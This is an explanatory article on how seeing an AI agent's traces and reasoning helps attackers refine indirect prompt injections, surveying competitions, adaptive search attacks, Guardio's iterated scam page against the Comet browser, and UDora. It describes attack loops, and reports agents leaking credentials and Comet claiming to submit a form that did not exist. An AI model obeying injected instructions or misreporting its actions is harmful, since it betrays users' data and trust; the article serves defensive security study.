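# How visibility into an AI agent's intermediate steps helps attackers adapt

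## What are an agent's intermediate steps, and who can see them?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading their results. The model on its own only produces text, but tools let it search the web, open files, send email or run code. An agent may take dozens of steps between the user's request and its final answer. Engineers call the record of those steps a trace.

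Traces matter to security because agents read material that strangers wrote. An attacker can plant an instruction in an email or a web page and hope that someone else's agent obeys it. Most attempts fail. An attacker who could read the trace of a failed attempt would learn where it went wrong, and often why, and could rewrite the instruction before trying again. How much this helps beyond simply trying many times is an open question. It matters to the companies that build agents because they have to decide how much of an agent's working to show, and to whom.

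### The loop and the trace

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way. The agent software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a final reply or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a search term or a file name. If the output is a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final reply, which ends the turn. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

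Bolin points out that each new prompt begins with the previous one, unchanged, so the prompt grows with every round. By the tenth round, the model reads its instructions, the user's request and nine tool outputs as one long text. The software labels each item by type, but nothing in the mechanism forces the model to treat a sentence inside a tool output as information rather than an order.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called chain-of-thought, before they act or answer. In ReAct, a common research design, the agent alternates between a thought, an action and an observation. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, stored every test run as a series of these triples. A full trace also includes the final reply, so it has four parts: reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and the reply.

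### An inbox with one hostile message

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise their unread messages, one of which is hostile. The trace might look like this invented example.

1. **Reasoning:** "I need to see which messages are unread."
2. **Tool call:** `list_messages`, with the arguments folder = inbox and status = unread.
3. **Tool output:** Three senders and subject lines: a landlord about an inspection, a colleague about sales figures, and an unknown sender with a delivery notice.
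4. **Tool call:** `read_messages`, with the identifiers of all three.
5. **Tool output:** The full text of the messages. The landlord has moved the inspection to Thursday. The colleague wants the figures by Friday. The delivery notice includes a line telling any assistant that reads it to forward the user's latest bank statement to an outside address.
6. **Reasoning:** "The delivery notice contains an instruction aimed at me. It comes from the sender and not from the user, and forwarding a bank statement has nothing to do with a summary. I will ignore it."
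7. **Final reply:** "Your landlord has moved the inspection to Thursday, and your colleague needs the sales figures by Friday. There is also a delivery notice that looks like spam."

The attack failed, and the reply in step 7 gives almost no hint of how. The grounds are all in step 6.

### Injections and jailbreaks

The line in the delivery notice is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction hidden in content the agent reads and meant to make it serve the attacker instead of the user. Greshake and colleagues (2023) described the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*, when most work on hostile prompts assumed that the user typed them. They argued that applications built on language models blur the distinction between data and instructions, and they demonstrated attacks on real products, including Microsoft's Bing chat. The attacker only had to place text where the application was likely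 to retrieve it, and needed no access to the victim's session.

Attackers can also inject instructions through channels other than email. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of an employer whose system asks a model to assess a job candidate's CV. The candidate has inserted a line telling the model to recommend them above all others. The model receives the employer's trusted request and the untrusted CV together.

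A jailbreak is a different attack from an indirect injection, though people often use the terms loosely. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules, for instance by giving weapon-making advice that the developer trained it to refuse. The user is the attacker in that case, but the victim in an indirect injection. The action an injection attacker wants also may not break any general rule. An email assistant routinely forwards messages, for example, and forwarding the one the attacker wants is wrong only because the user didn't ask for it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) accordingly classifies jailbreaks under weaknesses of the model itself and prompt injection under the layer where the agent uses its tools.

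The two attackers also differ in what they can see. A jailbreaker uses the product directly and sees whatever it displays, while the sender of the delivery notice can't see the user's screen.

### How researchers describe and score attacks

Any test of an attack assumes a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, sees and controls. A large public competition run by the security company Gray Swan shows how much the threat model can matter. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the competition, in which 464 participants attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. In one scenario, similar to the inbox example above, the attacker uses a fake marketing email to tell the assistant to mark an urgent deadline message as read and leave it out of the summary.

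Participants controlled only one passage in one source, such as the body of that email. But they knew which tool call they had to provoke and saw how the agent responded. They could also read the conversation up to that point, including which tools the agent had used. Dziemian and colleagues say that real attackers usually see much less, and they present their results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind rather than an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

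The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. In the competition it ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts succeeded, or about 3.2%. Participants could see the response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 attempts. The success rate is nearly 13% if only submissions are counted.

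Some researchers instead count the share of test cases in which the attacker succeeds within a stated number of attempts, which gives even higher figures. Attempts are not fully independent, but if they were, a 3.2% chance of success per attempt would give an attacker with twenty tries at one target a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once.

A success rate also groups together attacks that failed for different reasons. In Rashidi's experiments on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak OpenAI model, the agent obeyed an instruction planted in the first tool output in 12 of 20 trials. In six of the eight failures, the agent read the instruction but did not act on it, and in the other two, the run ended before the agent reached it. When Rashidi moved the instruction to the second tool output, the agent obeyed in 4 trials, and in 13 of the 16 failures it never reached the instruction.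 These rates are a poor guide to other models, since Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed in none of the same tests.

The distinction is more useful than the rates. An attacker with only pass/fail feedback cannot tell a refusal from an unopened message, and might spend days rewording a message that no agent has read. The list of tool calls in a trace would usually show whether the agent opened it.

Attacks also differ in whether they respond to the target. A static attack is a text fixed in advance, like the stored examples in most test sets. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text based on how the target or its defence responds. Dziemian and colleagues warn that static test sets go out of date quickly, and they point to 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past defences with reported attack success rates of zero. A zero on a static test shows that a defence stops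 those particular texts, but it is much weaker evidence that the defence will stop an attacker who rewrites them.

### Who sees what

Companies guard reasoning more closely than any other part of a trace, and it comes in three forms. Raw chain-of-thought is the reasoning as the model wrote it. Summarised chain-of-thought is a shorter, readable account of that reasoning, which a different model may write. Encrypted chain-of-thought is the full reasoning, scrambled so that the customer's software can store it and send it back but only the provider's servers can read it.

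The main American providers have similar defaults for developers who build on their models. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns the raw reasoning, and recent models return a summary only if the developer requests it. OpenAI also withholds raw reasoning and provides summaries only on request, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement. A model still needs its earlier reasoning after each tool call, so all three companies can send the developer's software an encrypted copy to pass back.

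Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company encrypts reasoning to hinder distillation, the practice of training another model on Claude's output without permission. Injection is therefore not the main reason for this secrecy. The paper also notes that reasoning can contain private information. On several of Anthropic's newest models, only the account that produced an encrypted block, or a linked account, can use it, which helps keep a shared or leaked transcript from exposing the reasoning.

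The table sets out what different people can see of the inbox assistant's run, assuming ordinary settings and a model that its developer hosts.

| Observer | In the inbox example | Sees by default |
|---|---|---|
| User | Owner of the inbox | The final reply and, in most products, a history of tool calls; a summary of the reasoning if the product displays one |
| Author of content the agent reads | Sender of the delivery notice | No part of the trace, only outside effects such as a forwarded bank statement arriving |
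| Tool provider | The email service | Calls to its own tools, with their arguments, and the outputs it sends back |
| Reader of logs | An engineer at the company that built the assistant | Model replies, tool calls and tool outputs, step by step; reasoning as a summary or in encrypted form, if at all |
| Model developer | The company that runs the underlying model | Everything that passes through its servers, including raw reasoning |

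Some of these rows need qualifying. Dziemian and colleagues observe that most agent interfaces offer a history of tool calls, but that it is too long and complex to check in practice, so users tend to rely on the final reply. Some products may also show commentary as the agent works. For example, Anthropic's newer models can write short progress updates between tool calls, but users see them only if the developer turns the display on.

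The row for tool providers follows from the loop, since whoever runs a tool must receive its arguments and return its output. Providers will vary in what they record.

OpenAI's guide to its agent logs describes sessions that readers can expand into turns, and turns they can expand into individual model responses and tool calls with their recorded data. Reasoning is much harder to find in logs. In the blog post *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for the reasoning in session files that Anthropic's coding agent had saved to disk, and finding a long encrypted signature with no text.

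In the model developer's row, "sees" means that the company's servers can process the material. Policy and contract determine whether staff can look at it and whether the company keeps it. According to Bolin, when customers opt out of data retention, OpenAI keeps the decryption key but not the data. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can read the raw reasoning, while the original developer sees nothing.

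The hostile sender, who writes the injection, would gain more from reading a trace than anyone else in the table, but by default sees none of it. Outsiders occasionally see a trace through a shared transcript or an exposed log, but an attacker can hardly plan on that.

A simpler way for the sender to see the steps is to become a user too. The sender can open an account with the same email assistant, mail the hostile message to that account, ask for a summary and watch whatever steps the assistant shows its users. If the assistant ignores the message, the sender rewrites it and tries again. When a version works, the sender mails it to the victim. The victim's assistant processes that fixed text only once, but the sender found it through an adaptive search.

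A rehearsal of this kind may differ from the real attack because the victim's inbox holds other messages, the victim may phrase the request differently, and the account may have other tools or settings. The competition offers some evidence on how well finished attacks transfer. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several model families, which differ more than two accounts on the same product do. They caution that participants could reuse a strategy that had worked on one model against the next, which may make attacks look more transferable than they are. They also released 95 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, and failed against every closed model. An attacker who practises on a free model because its raw reasoning is visible may therefore end up with a message that works only on that model.

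## How does an attacker turn feedback into a better injection?

An attacker who tests injections on their own account has to decide after each failure what to change in the message. A person can do this by hand, but researchers often automate it by having one language model rewrite the injection and another judge how close each version came to working.

### Propose, score, select, update

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step loop that underlies most adaptive attacks on language models. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores each one by trying it on the target, selects the most promising, and updates whatever produces the next batch. The score can be based on anything the attacker observes by querying the target, from a bare pass or fail to the agent's replies, the outputs of its tools or a security filter's confidence. OpenAI has built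 an attacker for its own testing that reads the target's traces.

An attacker might try eight versions of the delivery notice and have all eight fail. In seven runs, the agent summarises the inbox and never mentions the hidden instruction. In the eighth, it writes that it won't forward a bank statement because the request has nothing to do with a summary. With pass/fail feedback, the attacker would see eight identical failures, but an attacker who can read the output can ask the rewriting model for variants that address the stated objection.

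In the search version of the loop, the rewriting model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes eight candidates per round. The attack software plants each one in the target's environment, runs the agent and collects its output. A separate critic model reads the output and scores the attempt from 1 to 10. The software stores each candidate with its output and score. It keeps the best candidates of different lengths and styles so that one promising approach doesn't displace the others. Before the next round, it shows the rewriting model a mixture of strong and random past attempts. The rewriting model's weights never change, so it improves only because its prompt contains a better record of past attempts.

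The reinforcement-learning version changes the attacker model's weights. The attacker, a model without safety training, gets five tries in a row at each test case. After each try, it receives the target's output and a score, and reflects on both before writing the next. Nasr and colleagues ran 32 of these sessions per case and used the scores to train the attacker to repeat what it did in the better sessions.

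Human attackers follow the same four steps with less record-keeping. In a contest the group ran, participants typed an injection into a web page, watched the agent respond, and revised the text or started again. The researchers also tried a version that uses gradients from inside the target model, but they consider such methods unreliable for text, and few attackers would have access to the gradients.

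### What the loop did to twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues tested these adaptive attacks on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The success rate against Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections, rose from 2% with a fixed attack to 96% with search. PIGuard, a filter meant to detect injected instructions, did better than most, but search still succeeded against it in 71% of cases.

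The table gives results for two models on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks with planted injections. The fixed attack is a standard template from AgentDojo. The search had up to 800 tries at each of 80 test cases. Spotlighting marks the text so the model can tell trusted from untrusted parts. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and the last four defences are filters.

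| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

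These are the shares of test cases in which an attack succeeded within 800 tries, so they aren't comparable with the 3.2% success rate for single attempts in the Gray Swan competition. The GPT-5 Mini columns stand out most because the fixed attack never worked on that model, with or without a defence.

We can't tell from the table how much of this is due to feedback, because the search differs from the fixed attack in several ways at once. It uses new texts, a strong rewriting model and hundreds of tries, as well as the target's outputs. The number of tries gives a hint, though. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, the median successful search needed 13 tries. At eight candidates per round, that is roughly the second round, so the attacker had made little use of feedback. Against GPT-5 Mini the median was 58 tries, or about eight rounds. Both medians leave out the cases where the search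 failed. I think a capable rewriting model and a handful of tries are enough for an easy target, and that feedback matters more for a hard one.

The same pattern holds for newer models than those in the table. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tests browser agents on 1,024 tasks, first with fixed injections and then with injections adapted to the target over up to 64 attempts per task. The fixed injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of tasks. The adapted ones succeeded on 31% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% for the other five models. Here too, the adaptive attacker had both more tries and more information.

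### Why pass or fail is a poor guide

Nasr and colleagues feed the target's outputs back to the rewriting model. They argue that an attacker who learns only whether each attempt succeeded has no basis for choosing among the failed ones, so the search is close to random. They offer this as a reason for their design, not as a measured result, but the logic is easy to check with a toy case.

Suppose an injection has ten features, such as whether it sounds official and whether it comes before or after the ordinary text. Each can be right or wrong, and the injection works only if all ten are right. That makes 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 combinations. With pass/fail feedback, the attacker can do no better than try them one at a time. The right one is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, so the attacker needs an average of (1 + 1,024) / 2, or about 512, tries.

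Now suppose that after each failure the agent names one feature that was wrong, and the attacker corrects it and tries again. A random first guess gets five of the ten features wrong on average, so the mean is 6 tries, the first plus five corrections. If all ten are wrong, it takes 11. Each named mistake rules out half of the remaining combinations, whereas a bare failure rules out only one. The gap grows quickly with the number of features. With twenty, the mean is about 524,000 tries with bare failures and 11 with named mistakes.

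Even if the agent didn't name the mistake, an attacker who saw only how many features were right could change one at a time, watch the count go up or down, and finish in at most 11 tries. Most of the attacker's advantage comes from partial credit of any kind, which is why so many automated attacks focus on how they score each attempt.

Real agents differ from the toy in ways that mostly shrink the gap:

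- **Many texts work.** The toy has one solution in 1,024. If one plausible text in fifty succeeds, blind guessing takes fifty tries on average, and a good rewriting model starts with plausible texts.
- **The attacker doesn't have the list.** Nobody hands over ten features with two settings each. The attacker has to work out what "sounds suspicious" means and how to fix it.
- **Agents are noisy.** The same text can fail on one run and succeed on the next. An attacker who crosses off each failure could discard the right combination after one unlucky run, and one who reads objections could "fix" something that wasn't broken. Both have to repeat tests.
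- **Features interact.** A more official tone might answer one objection and raise another, so the attacker can't always correct mistakes one at a time.

Objections can also be wrong, because a model's stated reason for ignoring an instruction may not be what actually stopped it. Suppose that in the toy example, one objection in four names a feature that was already right, and the attacker changes it. The mean number of tries then rises from 6 to about 11. If half the objections are wrong, it rises to about 74, which is still far below 512. An attacker who kept a record of what had helped would need fewer tries.

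In principle, more information can't hurt the best possible attacker. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) make this point in *CoER* about an attacker that plants several injections during a single run of an agent and, before writing each one, sees the agent's visible steps but not its private reasoning. With the same number of injections, this attacker could always ignore the steps and do what it would have done without them. But an actual rewriting model may follow a misleading objection for several rounds.

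### Building a score from weaker signals

Attackers who can't read an explanation have looked for other signs of partial progress, such as the probability that the target model assigns to the output they want. Even when the agent refuses, a rise in the probability of the desired tool call might show that the new wording is an improvement. Nasr and colleagues found this signal "not useful" for their search.

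Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini allow a rough comparison. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built synthetic conversations containing a passport number, a social security number or a password reset token. The attacker planted text in an email or calendar event and tried to make Gemini send out the secret through a tool call. Since the attacker didn't know the secret or the conversation in advance, one text had to work across many conversations, so the researchers tested it on 500 that the attacker had not used to develop it.

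Two of their attacks use the probability that the target will make the call the attacker wants. In Actor-Critic, one model proposes a text, the target returns this probability, and a second model suggests improvements. In Beam Search, the attacker adds random fragments to the end of the text and keeps those that raise the probability. The third attack, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), uses only the text that Gemini produces. It expands promising candidates and drops weak ones.

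TAP still needed a score. Shi and colleagues first had a model grade the responses, as jailbreak researchers do, but found this didn't help because the call either contained the secret or didn't. They settled on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn Gemini's output into the desired tool call. With this score, a call to the right tool without the secret rates better than an unrelated reply.

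Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, TAP, the text-only attack, had the highest success rate in 10 of 12 settings. Across all 12, TAP succeeded 88% of the time on average, compared with 71% for Beam Search and 55% for Actor-Critic. TAP never needed more than 4,860 queries to find its best text, while Beam Search needed at least 12,500 and in one setting 250,000. The main exception was stealing reset tokens through emails in a structured format, where TAP succeeded 12% of the time and Beam Search 86%.

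Shi and colleagues give several reasons why probabilities were a poor guide. Averaging probabilities over a long tool call can hide the one unlikely step that matters, such as starting the call. The measure also penalises differences in spacing or quotation marks that wouldn't stop the attack. In a separate experiment, they saw little correlation between the probability of the desired call and how often the attack succeeded.

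The three attacks differ in the text they produce as well as the feedback they receive, so their results don't establish that readable text is generally more useful than probabilities. Beam Search produces strings of nonsense, which a model can learn to resist. After Google trained Gemini 2.5 on all three kinds of attack, Beam Search's success rate fell from 99% to zero in one calendar setting, while TAP's fell only from 100% to 95%. Actor-Critic is the fairer comparison with TAP because both produce ordinary prose, but their search procedures still differ.

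Pass/fail feedback can become a graded score if the attacker tests one text on many cases. In another of the Gemini experiments, the attacker made random changes to the spelling and capitalization of an injection and kept whichever version succeeded most often across 1,000 training conversations. The attacker only counted successes, and no model read the outputs or rewrote the injection in response. Over 100 steps, the injection's success rate rose from 8% to 44% on the training conversations and from 4% to 32% on a separate set.

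*AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack based on this idea. The attacker sees only whether each attempt succeeded, for instance by checking whether an email arrived. The attack starts with a collection of injection templates, uses a small model to shorten, expand, rephrase or combine them, and tries each new version on a sample of tasks. A version's score is the share of tasks on which it succeeds, plus a bonus for succeeding on tasks that every earlier version had failed. A selection rule picks high-scoring versions for further rewriting but gives extra weight to those it has seldom tried.

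On AgentDojo, with an agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini, AgentVigil succeeded on 71% of tasks, against 38% for the handwritten attacks supplied with the test. On a set of web-browsing tasks with GPT-4o, it succeeded on 70%, against 36%. Most of the gain on AgentDojo came before any feedback. The starting templates alone succeeded on 63% of tasks there and on 54% of the web tasks, so the feedback loop added 8 and 16 percentage points. These gains overstate the value of the feedback, because a task counts as a success if any version of the injection works, so the success rate can only rise as more versions are tried. But Wang and colleagues found that progress was markedly slower when they replaced the scoring and selection with random choice, so the loop contributed something.

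Attackers can also use a model's guess in place of feedback they can't see. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, object that the search by Nasr and colleagues relies on seeing the victim's full output, which the sender of a hostile email usually can't. A sender who rehearses on their own account can see a good deal of it, however. Chen and colleagues' attacker receives feedback on whether the injection worked and, in the main tests, whether the agent also finished the user's task. GPT-4o-mini also compares each new injection with the best one so far and estimates which is more likely to succeed, without seeing how the target responded.

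The guess helped most against the harder target. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, removing it cut the attack's success rate against GPT-5-nano from 37% to 25%, but against the weaker GPT-4.1-nano only from 98% to 95%. An attacker can therefore recover some partial credit without seeing any of the agent's steps, because language models can predict fairly well what will persuade other language models.

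Chen and colleagues also rebuilt the search attack without access to the victim's outputs, and it succeeded against GPT-5-nano in only 14% of cases. Their version also used a far smaller rewriting model and 260 tries instead of 800, so we can't tell which of the three changes lowered the success rate.

Some newer attacks judge success separately from guiding the next rewrite. In *Divide and Inject* (2026), one judge decides whether the attack succeeded, and only its verdict counts towards the published success rate. If the attack failed, a second judge grades it from 1 to 9 and suggests an improvement. The rewriting model then receives the grade, the suggestion and the list of tool calls the agent made. Using separate judges guards against a problem Nasr and colleagues encountered, where the attacker model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times without defeating the defence.

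### What the human contestants could see

The contest run by Nasr and colleagues had more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. A successful injection earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, so participants had a reason to keep shortening injections that already worked. The researchers report that participants beat every challenge.

The researchers compared people with the automated search on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The researchers stress that people did this with "only limited information and feedback from the target system".

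The contest hid the models' names and didn't tell participants whether a defence was in place. But contestants could watch a live stream of the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and then learned whether the attack had worked. For the GPT-5 and Gemini models, whose makers withhold raw reasoning, the stream presumably showed a summary of the reasoning at most. Even that gives an attacker much more information than a pass-or-fail result, and it may be more useful than the model's name for working out why an injection failed.

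We therefore can't tell how much of the gap between 100% and 69% comes from human skill and how much from visibility. People may be better at inventing injections, or they may have done better because they could watch the agent notice the injection, hesitate or never open the message. The search instead received the target's text output and a critic's score, which is good feedback but different from what people saw.

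The number of attackers also matters, because the human figure counts a scenario as beaten if anyone beat it, and up to about 500 people tried each one, while the search had a single run with no restarts. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that several runs would help the search considerably. Individual people's results were much closer to the search's. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

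Most human submissions failed, too. Against MELON, a defence that runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls, between 0.0% and 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model. If every challenge was beaten, the 0.0% must be rounded down from a success rate below 1 in 2,000. Even with a good view of the agent, contestants collectively needed a great many attempts. To measure how much that view helped, someone would have to rerun the contest and show half the participants only whether each attempt passed or failed.

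## What does the agent's reasoning give away?

An attacker who read why the inbox assistant ignored the delivery notice would learn which cue raised suspicion, a line addressed to any assistant that reads the message. They would also learn which rule the agent thought applied, which was to do only what the user asked. They could also tell how close the agent came to complying, and in this case it did not come close.

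If the agent's reasoning reveals the cue that made it suspicious, the attacker can usually reword or delete that line. A rule, such as taking instructions only from the user, is harder to get around because the sender can't become the user, but an attacker who knows the rule also knows what kind of pretext to look for. The reasoning can also show how close the agent came to complying, which helps the attacker decide which drafts to keep. A draft that leads the agent to write "the user may want this, but I should ask first" is more promising than one it dismisses as spam.

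Reasoning from successful attacks is informative too. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) includes a run in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to collect negative reviews from a website. The injection was disguised as a policy announcement that required visitors to accept terms. The model reasoned that the announcement was blocking access to the content, and complied. On a related task, it resisted a differently framed injection. An attacker who saw both traces would have good reason to keep presenting injections as obstacles to the user's task.

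### Guardio's scam page

The best-known demonstration that attackers can learn from an agent's reasoning comes from Guardio, a security company whose products detect online scams. Its *AgenticBlabbering* describes a test on Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity with a built-in agent that can click, type and log in for the user. The model runs on Perplexity's servers and sends commands to the browser, and Guardio's researchers recorded the traffic between the two on their own machine. It contained the agent's reasoning, its tool calls, screenshots of the pages it visited and its doubts about whether they were safe. According to Guardio, this was far more than Comet displays in its chat panel.

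Guardio's researchers then built software to improve a scam page automatically. In the scenario, a user has received an invoice from a fake pet supply store and asks Comet to log in to their account and submit a refund form. The researchers started with a terrible page to provoke a strong rejection. The software sent Comet to the page, captured the stream, turned the agent's objections into a list of changes, rebuilt the page and tried again with the same request.

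| Round | Comet's reaction | Main objections | Changes for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Took a screenshot and gave a loud phishing warning | Crude design; an awkward banner assuring visitors that their information was safe | More professional design; no banner |
| 2 | Gave a calmer and more specific warning | Generic details; a login process typical of phishing | Personal greeting, more structure, signs of a real business |
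| 3 | Took a screenshot, read the page's text, then gave a warning | A security notice about a new device; urgency combined with claims of trustworthiness | More convincing business details; no security notice; no mixing of urgency and trust claims |
| 4 | Ran its checks and logged in | None of substance | |

In the fourth round, Comet gave the simulated attacker the login details and other private information. It also reported submitting the refund form, which did not exist. The whole process took under four minutes.

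This is phishing rather than prompt injection, because the page deceived Comet about whose site it was but didn't tell it to do anything the user hadn't asked for. The feedback works the same way in both. Guardio compares its software to a generative adversarial network, in which one model produces fakes, another tries to spot them, and both improve. Comet never changed, so the process was closer to the search by Nasr and colleagues, except that it used one candidate per round and written objections instead of a score.

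Most of the agent's objections in the first two rounds would not have surprised a scammer, who already knows that a fake shop should look professional. But in the third round, Guardio points out, fear-driven tactics that work well on people made the agent suspicious. A scammer used to human victims would probably have kept the security notice, so the attacker learned something from the agent's objections that they might not have learned from experience.

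But Guardio reports no run in which the software was given only the fact that Comet had rejected the page. A capable model told three times to make a terrible page more convincing might have produced a good enough one without Comet's reasons. Comet had also fallen for ordinary scams in an earlier Guardio test, *Scamlexity*, which used kinds of scams that had circulated for years. Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers* recounts that Comet bought a watch from a fake Walmart site with a visibly wrong logo and typed a bank username and password into a phishing page. The comparison is rough because Perplexity may have strengthened Comet between the two tests, but it suggests that the software succeeded partly by bringing a bad page up to the usual standard of scams.

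Other attackers have succeeded against the same kind of product with a single trick. Horne (2026), in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, reports that the security firm LayerX got all six AI browser tools it tested to leak data by presenting the request as part of a game. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reports that Comet was one of the six.

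It is also unclear which part of the recorded stream helped Guardio's software adapt. The stream held tool calls as well as reasoning, and Guardio learned that the page had passed the visual check when the agent switched from a screenshot to reading the page's text in round three. The warnings seem to have been ordinary replies that any Comet user could read, and the third listed the agent's concerns. Guardio doesn't distinguish between what its software learned from the hidden stream and what it could have learned from those warnings. If the warnings were enough, an attacker with an account could have done the same without intercepting anything.

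Chance could also have affected Guardio's result, which comes from one run of one scam on one product. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran injection tests many times and found that, with reasoning switched on, two runs of the same task ended the same way in only 65% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and the tasks. Comet might have accepted the third page on a second visit, or rejected the fourth. Guardio argues that a page that works on one copy of an agent will work on everyone who uses that agent, but showing this would take repeated runs on other accounts.

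Guardio has a commercial interest in showing that AI browsers are easy to scam. That is a reason to replicate the result, which would take few resources, rather than dismiss it. Guardio proposes that agents stop without explaining why.

Perplexity doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the study. Guardio mentions neither a disclosure to the company nor a reply. The Hacker News (2026), which received the report before publication, includes no comment from Perplexity on it, though it notes that the company had fixed separate Comet flaws found by Zenity Labs. Perplexity does work with security researchers. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an audit that Perplexity commissioned before the browser's launch. But when SquareX alleged a different vulnerability in Comet, a Perplexity spokesperson called the report "entirely false", according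 to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*.

### Steering the reasoning with UDora

Guardio's software read objections and responded to them. *UDora* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2025) uses an agent's reasoning more mechanically. The attack adds a string of text, often meaningless-looking, to something the agent reads and keeps adjusting the string until the agent's reasoning leads to the action the attacker wants.

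Older attacks of this type, such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adjust the string until the model is likely to begin its answer with a fixed phrase of agreement. That works less well on agents, which usually reason first and do so in different styles. UDora instead builds its target from the agent's own reasoning. It runs the agent, finds the places in the reasoning where the name of the attacker's chosen tool would fit best, and inserts the name there. It then changes the string to make the model more likely to write this altered reasoning itself. When the agent runs again with the new string, its reasoning changes, so UDora picks new places and repeats the process. On agents it could reliably beat, UDora needed 30 rounds or fewer on average.

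Zhang, Yang and Li tested it on two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, using three sets of tasks. InjecAgent plants instructions in tool outputs, and they chose 100 cases in which the instruction alone had failed. WebShop is a simulated shop where the attacker wants the agent to choose the wrong product, such as one that costs a thousand times too much. In AgentHarm, the user makes the harmful request, so those attacks are jailbreaks.

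| Test | Model | Fixed attack text | GCG | UDora, better mode | UDora, any setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Llama | 57% | 77% | 93% | 99% |
| InjecAgent | Ministral | 2% | 50% | 72% | 97% |
| WebShop | Llama | 8.5% | 15% | 56.8% | 61.8% |
| WebShop | Ministral | 28.3% | 51.8% | 81.8% | 91.5% |
| AgentHarm | Llama | 80.7% | 60.8% | 89.2% | 97.7% |
| AgentHarm | Ministral | 66.5% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |

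The last column contains the headline figures, where a case counts as a success if any of eight settings worked. This gives UDora eight chances, while GCG had one. The column before it is a fairer comparison, although it still uses the best result among several choices for the number of insertion points. On InjecAgent with Llama, the individual settings succeeded in 75% to 92% of cases, so the weakest did slightly worse than GCG.

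The comparison with GCG is still useful because both attacks had the same access to the model and, on InjecAgent and WebShop, the same number of steps. The main difference is that UDora kept adapting to the agent's reasoning. On WebShop with Llama, its success rate was nearly four times GCG's. On AgentHarm, where Ministral tended to call the tool without reasoning first, GCG did almost as well as UDora, which is consistent with UDora's advantage coming from the agent's reasoning.

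However, UDora needs much more than the text. It had full access to the model in the benchmark tests, and even its lighter form needs token probabilities, the chances the model assigned to each possible next word or piece of a word. Suppose the name of the target tool is four tokens long. To score each place in the reasoning, UDora counts how many opening tokens of the name the agent wrote there, adds the average probability of those tokens and the next one in the name, and divides by five. Say the agent wrote no part of the name at two places, but the first token had a 1% chance of appearing at one and a 20% chance at the other. The scores are 0.002 and 0.04, so the second place is more promising, but an attacker who could only read the text would score both at zero.

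Probabilities measure how close the agent came to a particular action, even when nothing in the text hints at it. Zhang, Yang and Li acknowledge that their attack can be less effective when the attacker has only the text. Their results are therefore little evidence of what someone could learn by reading a trace on a screen.

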